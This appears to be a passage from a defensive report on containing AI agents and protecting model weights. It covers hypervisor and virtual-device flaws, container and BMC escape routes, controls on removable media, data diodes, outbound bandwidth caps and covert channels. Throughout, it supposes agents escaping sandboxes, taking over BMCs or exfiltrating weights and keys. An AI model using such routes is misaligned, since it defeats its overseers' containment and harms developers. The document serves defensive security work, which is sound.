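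When a driver in a virtual machine sends a read command to a virtual disk, the processor pauses the virtual machine and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor passes the command to a program on the host, often QEMU, a free program that can imitate a whole computer. QEMU works out which part of the disk to read, reads it from an ordinary file on the host, copies it into the virtual machine's memory and signals that the read has finished.

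A virtual network card works much the same way, except that QEMU passes each packet to the host's network software. A virtual USB controller must imitate more, including the ports, the enumeration process and any attached devices. Those devices may be physical ones plugged into the host or files presented as flash drives.

Imitating old hardware exactly is slow because one operation can involve many registers. Cloud providers therefore often use virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in software. The driver puts a batch of requests in a queue in shared memory and notifies the host once. Each request gives the address and length of a block of the virtual machine's memory.

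With either method, a program on the host has to process values chosen inside the virtual machine. Suppose the virtual machine gives a packet's length as 1,500 bytes but then supplies 9,000. If the host program sets aside space for 1,500 bytes and copies all 9,000, it overwrites whatever comes next in its own memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to run their own code on the host. Every virtual device adds more code that could contain similar mistakes.

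Cinch and USBGuard protect a computer from hostile devices. Here the devices are trustworthy and the computer using them may not be.

An attacker usually needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine to exploit these flaws, because ordinary programs can't write to device registers. In an office this rules out many users, but developers often give an AI agent those rights because they expect the virtual machine to contain it.

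### VENOM and the virtual floppy drive

In May 2015, Linux vendors released fixes for VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. An attacker could use specially crafted floppy commands to overflow a buffer and run code with the privileges of the QEMU process (Matousek, 2015, *VENOM, don't get bitten*). ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2015-1439-1* (2015) rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10.

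Few virtual machines needed a floppy drive in 2015, but QEMU created a floppy controller for every virtual machine with a standard PC processor, and administrators couldn't remove or disable it, according to Red Hat's *VENOM*. A virtual machine was therefore exposed to attack through the controller even if its configuration listed no floppy drive.

The remedy was to update QEMU, then shut each virtual machine down completely and start it again. Restarting from inside the virtual machine wasn't enough, because the old QEMU process kept running. An agent test that ran for weeks could have remained vulnerable long after the administrator installed the update.

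Some systems also limited what an attacker could do after taking over QEMU. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that Ubuntu usually ran QEMU under a separate account and used AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to restrict QEMU's access to the host. An attacker would have needed another flaw to gain much access to the host.

### VMware's virtual USB controllers

VMware, now part of Broadcom, makes a server hypervisor, ESXi or ESX, and two desktop hypervisors, Workstation and Fusion. In March 2024, Broadcom's *VMSA-2024-0006* disclosed flaws in the virtual USB controllers of all three. In two of these flaws, the controller kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker might be able to put other data there before the controller used it again.

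Broadcom rated these two flaws 9.3 on the desktop products, where the attacker's code could run on the computer itself, and 8.4 on ESXi, where it would remain inside a sandbox around the process that runs the virtual machine. But the same advisory disclosed a way out of that sandbox, rated 7.9, and Broadcom considered the combination critical. A researcher who tests an agent in Workstation on a laptop doesn't have this sandbox.

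Broadcom released patches and, for the USB flaws, an official workaround, which is to remove every USB controller from the virtual machine. According to Broadcom's *How to remove USB controllers from a Virtual Machine*, the virtual machine can then no longer use physical USB devices attached to the host, or virtual flash drives and dongles. The default virtual keyboard and mouse don't use USB, so they keep working on most operating systems, though not on macOS. An agent that works from a command line would not need any of these devices.

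VMware's *VMSA-2024-0006* (2024), a set of questions and answers, warns that restoring a snapshot, or saved state, can undo the workaround by bringing back the USB controller. Agent testers often reset a virtual machine to a clean snapshot between runs. If they took the snapshot before removing the controller, every reset would restore the flaw.

VMware recommended removing unnecessary virtual devices in any case. Its script for finding them can also look for floppy drives, serial and parallel ports, sound cards and CD drives.

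In its support pages *VMware vSphere ESXi, Workstation and Fusion workaround for CVE-2019-5518 and CVE-2019-5519* and *Workaround Instructions for CVE-2021-22040 and CVE-2021-22041*, Broadcom gives the same temporary advice for earlier USB controller flaws. On 24 November 2026 the company disclosed another USB controller flaw, one of the 23 flaws in its *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026). Security NEXT's *「ESX」「vCenter」などVMware製品に23件の脆弱性* (2026) attributes it to an out-of-bounds write. As in 2024, the ESX sandbox contains the attack but the desktop products lack this protection, according to PCQuest's *VMware’s 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* (2026).

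The new flaw has a maximum severity of 9.3, and installing the fixed versions removes it. On ESX this requires restarting the host, according to Mynavi News' *VMware製品に新たな脆弱性23件、深刻度は最大9.8 認証回避や任意のコード実行の恐れ* (2026), so an operator has to move or stop its virtual machines first. The advisory's summary lists no workaround, but a virtual machine without a USB controller should not expose the faulty code. An organisation that removed all its virtual USB controllers in 2019 would probably have avoided the later flaws too.

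### Disks and network cards

A virtual machine can do without USB much more easily than without a disk, but virtual disks and network cards can have flaws too. In July 2025, VMware's virtual disk controller had a memory flaw that could let an administrator in the virtual machine run code on the host. On ESXi, the sandbox contained the flaw and only unsupported configurations were exposed, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

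A flaw in VMware's VMXNET3 virtual network card was more serious for servers. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026), published in July, rated it 9.3 on ESX and said, without mentioning the sandbox, that it could let an attacker run code on the host. The card's software hadn't properly checked data from the virtual machine, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). Broadcom offered a patch but no workaround. It said other models of virtual network card were unaffected, so an operator might have avoided the flaw by switching to one.

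In September, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0007* (2026) disclosed a different VMXNET3 flaw in Workstation and Fusion, also rated 9.3. Anyone who installed that month's update already had the version that Broadcom listed in November as the fix for the USB flaw.

### Firecracker's short device list

Firecracker is a free hypervisor from Amazon Web Services that offers very few devices. The basic set is a network card, a disk, a serial console for text, a channel for messages between the virtual machine and the host, and a keyboard controller that can only signal the virtual machine to shut down or restart. Later versions add a few optional devices, such as a source of random numbers. Firecracker has no USB controller, floppy drive, display or sound card.

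Leaving out unneeded virtual devices also saves time and memory. According to AWS, a small Firecracker virtual machine can start in as little as 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, and one host can create up to 150 virtual machines a second. A developer could therefore give each agent task a fresh virtual machine and delete it afterwards, instead of having tasks share one. Firecracker's developers also reported in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU.

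The basic set also lacks an accelerator, which the agent's virtual machine doesn't need if the model runs elsewhere.

A short device list reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's virtio code. An administrator in the virtual machine could change a queue's settings after the device had started using them, and so crash Firecracker or perhaps run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom kernel in the virtual machine, so an operator should choose the kernel and stop the agent from replacing it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 on the older scoring scale and 8.7 on the newer one.

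Upgrading to version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1 fixed the flaw. The earliest affected version was 1.13.0, so a newer feature probably introduced the flaw. Operators should therefore check what each update adds.

Firecracker also includes a program called the jailer, which confines each Firecracker process using standard Linux security features. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence if someone escapes the virtual machine. The bulletin concerns a flaw in the jailer that could overwrite files on the host.

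### PwnEscape

In October 2026 researchers disclosed an escape from Firecracker that used PwnEscape, a flaw in the host's network software. The escape did not rely on a flaw in Firecracker itself or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that Firecracker uses to run virtual machines. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports a severity of 9.3 for PwnEscape.

A virtual machine can have the host calculate a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Because the host didn't check this request properly, it could alter part of a packet it had already validated, and then read or write memory it shouldn't have.

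The first reports attributed the vulnerability to KVM. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reported that researchers found it through a bug bounty run by Vercel, a cloud company whose sandbox product uses Firecracker and KVM. The researchers showed they could read some of the host's memory on Vercel's production systems, but they gained full control only on their own laboratory machines. Clubic found no public evidence of malicious use.

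PwnEscape worked against Firecracker despite its short device list, because the list includes a network card. Packets from that card went on to the host's Linux network software, which is much larger than Firecracker. CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026) argues that counting known flaws is a poor way to judge a hypervisor's security, and that it is better to ask where a successful attack would end. A successful PwnEscape attack could give the attacker administrator control of the host.

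The fix was to update the host's kernel, which usually requires restarting the host. If the agent's task doesn't need a network card, an operator can also leave out the virtual one and send commands and results through the serial console or message channel. This would have prevented the PwnEscape attack, which used the virtual network card.

The researchers told Clubic's readers that they had found the flaw in three days, for less than $700 in model fees, using an automated system that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. People directed the work, checked the results and had their own machines to experiment on. An agent confined to a virtual machine would lack that help, but it could still study the Linux and Firecracker code, which is open source, if it had a copy.

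### Containers and device files

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel isolates from the others, giving them their own view of the file system and network. It has no virtual hardware or kernel of its own. Its programs make requests directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel they can reach may let them escape. Cybernews reported that a series of kernel flaws discovered with AI had eroded confidence in containers and that virtual machines were seen as the stronger boundary. PwnEscape shows that virtual machines also depend on the host's kernel, but a container usually exposes much more of it.

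Linux represents most devices as files in the `/dev` directory, and a program uses a device by opening its file. A container normally gets only a few harmless device files, such as a source of random numbers. The kernel also checks which devices the container may open, so creating a new device file inside the container doesn't by itself give access to the hardware.

An administrator can add more device files to a container. The file for a whole disk lets a program with enough privileges read every unencrypted file on that disk, regardless of file permissions. The file for a USB device lets a program send commands directly to the device. Container software also has a "privileged" mode that gives the container access to all the host's devices. People sometimes turn it on to get an unusual device working, but this removes most of the container's protection against an agent running inside it.

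Accelerators require an exception because the container needs the accelerator's device files and matching driver software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds both when the container starts, and part of the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host.

In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. One of the toolkit's privileged helper programs accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts. A malicious image could make the helper run code on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 and told users how to switch off the affected helper.

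An agent in a container that was already running couldn't exploit this directly, because the helper ran only when a container started. But coding agents often build and launch containers, and an agent that could do so on a server with accelerators had the access it needed. A developer can instead let the agent propose an image and have a separate system check it and start the container.

### Management software can put the devices back

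VMware administrators usually add and remove virtual devices through a central server called vCenter. The November 2026 advisory also covers a vCenter flaw, rated 9.8, that let anyone with network access to the server bypass its login. PCQuest reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had exploited an earlier vCenter flaw that September.

An intruder in vCenter could add a network card or USB controller to an agent's virtual machine, or copy the machine's whole disk. An agent that could reach vCenter and exploit a flaw in it could do the same to its own virtual machine.

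A dishonest administrator already has this access, so the logs are important. Broadcom's July 2026 advisory describes an ESX flaw that let an administrator carry out certain operations without leaving a record. Broadcom rated it only 2.7, perhaps because the attacker needs administrator rights. An AI developer worried about insiders should treat the flaw as more serious than its score.

### BMC virtual media

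A BMC can add devices to a physical server in much the same way. Guo and Tomlinson explain that BMCs connect to a separate management network and operate independently of the host's operating system. They can change firmware settings, install firmware updates and control how the server starts.

Many BMCs also offer virtual media, which administrators use to install an operating system without visiting the data centre. The administrator opens the BMC's web page and selects a disc image on a laptop or file server. The BMC then presents the image to the host as a USB or DVD drive over an internal USB connection. The host enumerates it like any other device and can boot from it, even if the server's USB sockets have been filled with glue.

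The operating system's rules may still apply to virtual devices. The example USBGuard list would block a virtual flash drive because it reports itself as storage. But whoever controls the BMC can restart the server from the image, so USBGuard won't be running. Disk encryption would still protect the stored data unless the server unlocks its disks automatically.

With virtual media, an outside attacker doesn't need someone on site to plug in a drive. An insider with a BMC password can attach an image from his desk, away from the cameras and bag searches.

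Data can also leave this way if the image is writable. A program on the host copies files to what looks like a local drive, and the files are stored on a computer elsewhere. Even at USB 2.0's maximum speed of 480 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than four and a half hours, and virtual media is usually slower. Source code or passwords would take much less time. An agent on the host can't select an image without access to the BMC, but it may be able to write to one that an administrator has left attached.

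### Attacks on the BMC

In 2019 the security company Eclypsium disclosed USBAnywhere, a set of flaws in Supermicro servers. The BMC's virtual media service handled logins poorly, and on some models a new connection could inherit the permissions of an earlier one. An attacker could then attach a virtual USB device over the network. Eclypsium found at least 47,000 of these BMCs exposed to the internet. Supermicro published new firmware and recommended keeping BMCs on an isolated private network.

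A more recent flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker bypass the login and take control of the BMC, either from the host or over the network. AMI, whose BMC firmware many server makers use, published an advisory in March 2025 that gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Each server maker had to release its own version of the firmware update that fixed it. That June, the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

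An agent's most important route to the BMC is through the host. Servers commonly have an internal connection between the operating system and the BMC, and on many of them a host administrator can use it to change BMC settings without the BMC's password. An agent running directly on the host with administrator rights may therefore be able to create its own BMC account. An agent in a virtual machine normally can't see this connection, but would gain access to it if it escaped and obtained administrator rights on the host.

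Guo and Tomlinson list several types of BMC weakness: credentials that leak through indirect signals, insecure programming interfaces that give full remote access, memory flaws, and ways to move from the BMC to the host. They also warn that someone who takes over a BMC may be able to plant malicious code in the server's UEFI firmware, where it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Wiping the server's disks may therefore not be enough after an agent escapes during a test, so the operator also needs to check or reinstall the firmware.

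### Securing the BMC

BMCs need a management network that ordinary servers and office computers can't reach. Only a few administrators' machines should be able to connect to it, and the BMCs shouldn't be able to connect to one another. Otherwise, an attacker who took over one could use it to attack the rest of the cluster. Some BMCs can share a network port with the host, so the operator should choose the dedicated port and turn sharing off.

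Network isolation does not block the internal connection between the host and the baseboard management controller (BMC). The operator has to disable or restrict that connection separately, then test the restriction by trying to change a BMC setting from the host with administrator rights.

Virtual media should be off unless someone needs it for a repair. A BMC administrator can turn it back on, so the regular comparison with an approved copy of the server's settings should include this setting. Without virtual media, staff need another way to install operating systems, usually over the network from a server they control. That server needs the same protection, since anyone who altered its images could put code on every machine that used them.

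The BMC should accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that attackers can't alter and that verifies software before it runs. This can stop an attacker from installing modified firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws. The Supermicro and AMI flaws were both in the manufacturers' own code. The BMC should also block older signed versions, because an attacker could install one to bring back a flaw that the operator had already fixed.

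## Moving data across the boundary, and limiting how fast it can leave

People will still need to move data in and out after a site closes its servers' ports, removes their virtual devices and isolates their BMCs. If the site hasn't planned how they should do this, they will probably use a flash drive. The site can supervise each transfer, install one-way links, or limit how much data can leave in a given time.

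### Why isolated systems still need transfers

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. Its software still has flaws, so administrators have to bring in patches. Researchers need new datasets, and manufacturers may ask for logs when their equipment fails.

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly. Training jobs therefore save frequent checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which a job can resume. Most checkpoints can stay in the cluster's own storage, but a developer may want to copy some to another site to continue training there or to keep as a backup.

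A patch might be a few hundred megabytes and only has to enter the environment, while a checkpoint of a large model is a terabyte or more and has to leave it. Anyone who intercepts the checkpoint may get most of the finished model's value. A site that uses the same drives and paperwork for both is probably too strict about the patch or too lax about the checkpoint.

### One approved transfer, from request to disposal

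An AI cluster with no outside connection may still need files from outside, such as a firmware fix from the maker of its accelerators. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (SP 1334, 2025), a two-page guide, covers how to carry such files in. NIST wrote it for industrial control systems, such as those in power plants and factories, but most of the advice also suits an AI cluster.

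NIST advises organisations to prohibit portable media unless someone has expressly authorised their use, and to limit each authorisation to specific people and purposes. The engineer must therefore start the transfer with a request that names the file, its version, the destination and the reason.

Unlike the guide, Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires two authorised people to approve the actions that the organisation considers most sensitive, especially those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on model weights, at least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. The site can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Changes to accelerator firmware should also need two people's approval, because altered firmware could switch off the accelerator's other protections.

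Next, the engineer collects a drive from a locked store. The organisation bought the drive and labelled it with its permitted users, systems and purpose. NIST treats drives from any other source as untrusted. Under MP-7, a related control in NIST's main catalogue of security controls, organisations restrict or prohibit chosen types of media on chosen systems. MP-7 also bans portable storage devices with no identifiable owner, so staff couldn't use a drive found in the car park even if it passed a virus scan.

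The engineer downloads the firmware on a connected computer, copies it to the drive and computes its hash. Comparing this hash with one computed at the destination shows whether the file changed on the way. The first hash has to travel separately, since anyone who could alter the file on the drive could also alter a hash stored next to it. A digital signature avoids this problem because only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can produce one. The site can keep the matching public key inside the air gap to check signatures.

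Neither check proves that the file is safe. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that used a malicious add-on package against PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models. If an engineer had downloaded that package and carried it to an isolated cluster, the hashes at both ends would have matched.

A separate machine then scans the drive for malware. NIST recommends this when the destination can't run a scanner. An AI developer should do it every time, because an agent with administrator rights on the destination could falsify the results of a scanner there. The scanning machine is exposed to every drive that enters the site, so it should have no connection to the cluster, and staff should regularly rebuild it from a clean copy.

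At the cluster, the engineer plugs in the drive with autorun turned off and write-protection turned on. Write-protection, which is meant for media that a system only needs to read, is one item on NIST's list, but it may be the most useful one against an agent because it stops the agent from copying data onto the drive.

Like other restrictions on a privileged agent, the write-protection has to be in hardware. The site can use a write blocker, an adapter that passes on read commands and drops write commands. The switch on an SD card is not enough because it only sends a signal that the host can ignore.

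Inserting a drive should trigger an alert and create a log entry. NIST suggests recording the system, the user, the drive's serial number, the date and the time. An AI developer should also record the file names, sizes and hashes. Without them, the log wouldn't show whether someone had transferred a small patch or a terabyte of model weights.

NIST also recommends scanning the drive after use. This scan looks for malware, so it would probably not flag an encrypted file of model weights. Staff should reformat the drive before using it on different equipment. Before disposing of it, they should sanitise it (remove the data so that nobody can recover it) and document who approved this. A quick reformat leaves most of the data in place. Even overwriting can miss some of it, because flash drives have spare memory that the host can't address.

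The safest way to bring in a small file is on a drive that never leaves the secure area. Staff can destroy the drive there, and a new one costs very little.

### GoldenJackal

A drive that people carry back and forth between an isolated computer and a connected one can act as a slow network connection. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the security company ESET, describes how an espionage group exploited this. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

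In both places the group had tools for reaching air-gapped computers. At the embassy, USB drives that moved between connected and isolated computers could carry the group's programs in and information back out. ESET couldn't determine how the group first got in, and it never found some of the components it believes were involved.

Agent.btz had used flash drives to reach isolated military networks more than a decade earlier, but the attackers' tools were new. ESET saw the tools from the 2019 attack only once, and scanners are best at recognising malware that someone has already analysed. A scan before and after each use might therefore have found nothing.

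A write-protected drive for incoming files would have been more reliable, because the isolated computer could not have written to it. Outgoing files would still have needed a second drive, where malware could have hidden data. To find that data, someone would have had to compare everything on the drive with a list of approved files, using a computer that the attackers didn't control.

### One-way links

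A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A typical one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software is running there. Hardware that enforces one-way flows is one option listed in AC-4, the NIST control on information flow that Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft.

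Most file transfers over a network rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, and a diode prevents this. The sender has to repeat the data or add redundant information so that the receiver can recover anything lost. The sender also can't tell whether a file arrived intact, so someone on the receiving side has to check the hash and report any problem by another route.

A data diode's protection depends on which way it points. One pointing into the cluster lets patches and datasets in but can't be used to send weights out. It doesn't stop malicious code from arriving. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges without needing a connection back to its creators, and poisoned training data can also do harm without one.

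A diode pointing out of the cluster lets a security team collect logs without giving outsiders a way to send in commands. But it doesn't keep data secret, because an agent or insider who controls the sending computer could put model weights into the log stream. A fast diode would carry them out as quickly as an ordinary cable.

Some tasks need data to move in both directions. A cluster that serves a model, for example, has to receive prompts and return answers, which a single diode can't do. Installing two diodes that point in opposite directions recreates a two-way connection, so the site depends on whatever filters it puts between them. Diodes are better suited to one-way jobs, such as delivering updates or exporting logs.

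A diode also protects only the connection it sits on. If sending a file through it takes a day of paperwork, somebody will be tempted to use a flash drive instead.

### Screening data from outside

Malware scanners look for harmful programs, so they would not flag ordinary text that could harm an AI system. For example, a document in a training dataset may be designed to teach the model a hidden behaviour, and a code comment may contain instructions aimed at an agent that reads it.

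Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a staging area for all outside data, physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools there screen the data for attempts to poison a model's training, attempts to bypass its safety rules (jailbreaks), and inputs crafted to make it fail. The requirement covers anything a model might take as input, including code, configuration files, images, audio and video. Data that passes may move to the internal systems, and the rest goes into quarantine.

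People then review all or a sample of the quarantined data. This helps the site correct false alarms, but the control doesn't require anyone to review data that the tools have passed, so human reviewers may never see an attack that gets past the automated screening.

The draft describes robust detection as "an open research problem" and the best available screening measures as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It calls for organisations to fund research into better methods, and its main open questions include whether robust detection is achievable at all.

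In the meantime, organisations have to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that they can screen it again when the tools improve. Rescreening works well for data still in storage. But if a model has already trained on a poisoned document, deleting the document doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and the developer may have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

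The staging area is still useful because it gives the site one place to inspect incoming data and stops unscreened files from going straight to a training job. But data that has passed through staging could contain an attacker's instructions, and an agent that reads it could follow them, so the site also has to limit what can leave.

### A hardware cap on outbound data

Model weights are much larger than most valuable secrets. In Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this might make them much easier to protect, and proposes limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold a model. If the only cable out of a server can carry 100 gigabytes a day, even an attacker with full control of the server can't send data out any faster.

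Thiergart and colleagues build this idea into their version of SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. They place protected models in Weight Enclaves, isolated sections of the developer's network that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. They require hardware to limit how fast data can leave each enclave, and they want the limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

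A privileged agent must also be unable to raise or bypass the cap on transfer speed. The cap can be enforced by a link that physically cannot carry data any faster, or by a separate device whose settings staff can change only in person.

The cap also has to cover every route out of the enclave. BMC virtual media on a forgotten management network could carry data out far faster than a strict cap would allow. SC-7(10) requires organisations to test for exfiltration regularly. A useful test would be to give a tester administrator rights on a server in the enclave and measure how quickly they can send out a large dummy file.

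Guo and Tomlinson mention a similar measure. They say some high-security sites can limit the rate of their incoming and outgoing data transfer nodes, the gateways that move large amounts of data between a data centre's internal storage and outside systems. They give no figures and don't say whether hardware enforces the limits.

They also list rate limiting as a function of an AI gateway, which handles customers' requests to a model. Rate limiting usually caps how many requests each customer can make. This protects the service from overload but doesn't necessarily restrict the total amount of data that can leave.

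### How long a model takes to leave

The minimum time to send a model through a capped link is

T = 8Pb / (cR)

where T is the time in seconds, P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes used to store each parameter, c is the compression factor, and R is the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A compression factor of 1 means no compression, and a factor of 2 means that the thief has halved the model's size.

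A model with one trillion (10^12) parameters, stored uncompressed at one byte each, contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief would probably compress the model before copying it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small model about 16-fold with little loss of performance, and suggests that larger models might compress further. That figure is relative to two bytes per parameter, so the factor is about 8 for a model already stored at one byte per parameter.

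| Outbound cap | Model, uncompressed | Model, compressed 8-fold | 4-kilobyte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 3 microseconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 116 days | 0.3 seconds |

The main weakness of a cap, shown in the last column, is that no usable cap could be slow enough to stop a small file from leaving. At 1 megabit per second, a 4-kilobyte file, large enough to hold an encryption key, leaves in about 0.03 seconds. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, needs only the key to decrypt them.

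Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to keep their keys in dedicated hardware that the host can't access, which matters more for protecting keys than any limit on the network. A cap also does little to protect other small secrets, including some of the AI research and software the draft aims to protect because it could help a rival build a similar model. Ten megabytes of source code would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second cap in 80 seconds, and a page describing a new training method would take a fraction of a second.

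Slowing the theft of the weights themselves helps only if someone detects it in time. The second GoldenJackal campaign lasted about 22 months, long enough to send out the uncompressed model seven times at 1 megabit per second. The SL5 draft assumes attackers will spend years on an operation, so neither 93 days nor 12 days is a comfortable margin.

However, the formula assumes that the thief uses the whole link, which would crowd out legitimate traffic, and people would notice. A thief who used only 1% of the link to stay hidden would need about 25 years to copy the uncompressed model, or just over three years with 8-fold compression. The draft therefore asks organisations to track bandwidth use and watch for unusual traffic patterns. These measures can fail, but they make it harder to steal the model quickly without being detected.

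### Are weights much larger than the outputs?

A cap on outbound data works only if legitimate outputs fit within it. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the organisation needs other controls, which the draft doesn't specify.

The assumption looks doubtful for a model that serves the public. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, which is the size of the trillion-parameter model in the example. A cap high enough for this text, about 93 megabits per second, would also be high enough for the whole model to be copied out in a day.

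A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also says it is reasonably likely that a company's total outflow in normal commercial operation is similar in scale to the weights of its most capable model. According to the reply, this is enough for upload limits to make sense, but SL5 assumes a much bigger difference between the two.

Compressing the outputs lets the developer set a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, explain that a standard compression program reduces most text to about a third of its size, while methods that use a language model to predict the next piece of text can reach about a tenth. If the developer compressed its terabyte of daily text to a tenth, it could lower the cap to about 9 megabits per second, and stealing the uncompressed model would take ten days. But a thief who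 compressed the weights 8-fold could get them out in 30 hours.

A large service would probably run its model at several sites, each with its own cap on outgoing data. If ten sites shared the traffic equally, an intruder at one of them would need ten times as long to copy the weights as at a single site handling all the traffic. Someone with access to all ten could take a different part of the model from each, so a developer should add up the caps at every site that holds the same weights.

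Rinberg and colleagues tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a large model inside the boundary only answers yes-or-no questions. A smaller model outside asks the questions and writes the reply, so ten answers send ten bits across the boundary. In tests with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, this let the small model solve 7% to 72% of the problems that only the large one had solved before, depending on the benchmark.

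Much of this improvement didn't depend on the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it recovered almost as many problems on most of the benchmarks, and slightly more on two. The researchers also gave the large model the correct answers for reference, which wouldn't be available in normal use. The results don't yet show that a company could run a useful service through such a narrow link.

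The assumption is more plausible in the situation SL5 is mainly meant for, in which a developer uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A cap of 1 megabit per second allows 125,000 bytes per second. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, the unit in which models produce text, so the link could carry about 31,000 tokens per second. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, that would be enough for about 600 agents writing continuously, or about 6,000 if the developer compressed the text to a tenth of its size.

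The draft suggests several ways to reduce the traffic further. The developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave, or send out only combined results. The developer can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic doesn't cross the boundary. Finally, the most capable model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

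These methods work for text. A single high-definition video stream needs about 5 megabits per second, so a model that generates video couldn't serve even one viewer in real time through the 1-megabit cap. Checkpoints are an even clearer exception, because the output is the model itself.

### Drives for whatever exceeds the cap

Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media with suitable physical protection. A site with a strict network limit therefore has to use removable media for these transfers, even though its other controls are meant to eliminate such media.

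Weights can leave a data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through its internet connection (Karvonen 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). If the physical security is perfect, only the connection needs guarding. But once the network is too slow for stealing a model, a thief will concentrate on the drives.

The Pentagon allowed flash drives again partly because its units in the field had slow connections. An AI developer that strictly caps how fast data can leave makes its own connection slow on purpose, so its staff will have the same reason to ask for drives.

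Training one model at several sites would make the problem worse. In the draft's speculative example, the sites exchange gradients, the adjustments calculated during training, once a day on physical media. For a trillion-parameter model, each exchange could involve about a terabyte. Two sites that each sent one drive a day would make 730 deliveries a year. Each site would send out an average of 93 megabits per second, 93 times what a 1-megabit-per-second cap allows, and the cap doesn't cover data carried on drives.

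Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may make this kind of training infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance network links could be made secure enough, and for ideas about how to train under the present rule. They also do not specify the level of the cap. A very low cap would force people to use drives even for ordinary logs. At 1 megabit per second, 5 gigabytes of logs would take 11 hours, which is tolerable, but 100 gigabytes would take more than nine days. A developer that often needs to export that much might be safer with a somewhat higher cap and fewer drives.

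The drives that remain need stricter rules than the one carrying the firmware fix. The site can't write-protect them, because their purpose is to take data out, and it can't detect theft by the amount of data on them, because they are supposed to hold a model. One dedicated computer should write them. No agent should run on that computer, and no other machine in the enclave should be allowed to use removable media. The two people who approve the transfer should have a list of the files that belong on the drive, with their hashes, and the receiving site should check that the drive contains nothing else.

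Encryption protects a missing drive only while the key stays secret, and a key could leak over the capped network connection in a fraction of a second. The destination can avoid this by creating a pair of keys in its own secure hardware and sending out only the public one. The sending site can then encrypt the drive but can't decrypt it, so an insider or agent there has no secret key to leak. They might still replace the public key with one of their own, which would let them or an accomplice decrypt the drive in transit, so changing the key on the export computer should also require two people's approval.

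## What a capable agent can do with the channels that remain

An agent can send a command to another machine or a request to a technician even through a tightly capped connection. The problem of stopping a program from communicating predates USB and goes back to when unrelated customers shared one large computer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to anyone else. If a company rents a payroll program that miscalculates wages, the wrong figures are evidence of the fault, but there will usually be no sign if the program leaks the wages to its author.

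Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program has to produce, such as the bill for its services. A dishonest program could encode a few bits of data in the amount.
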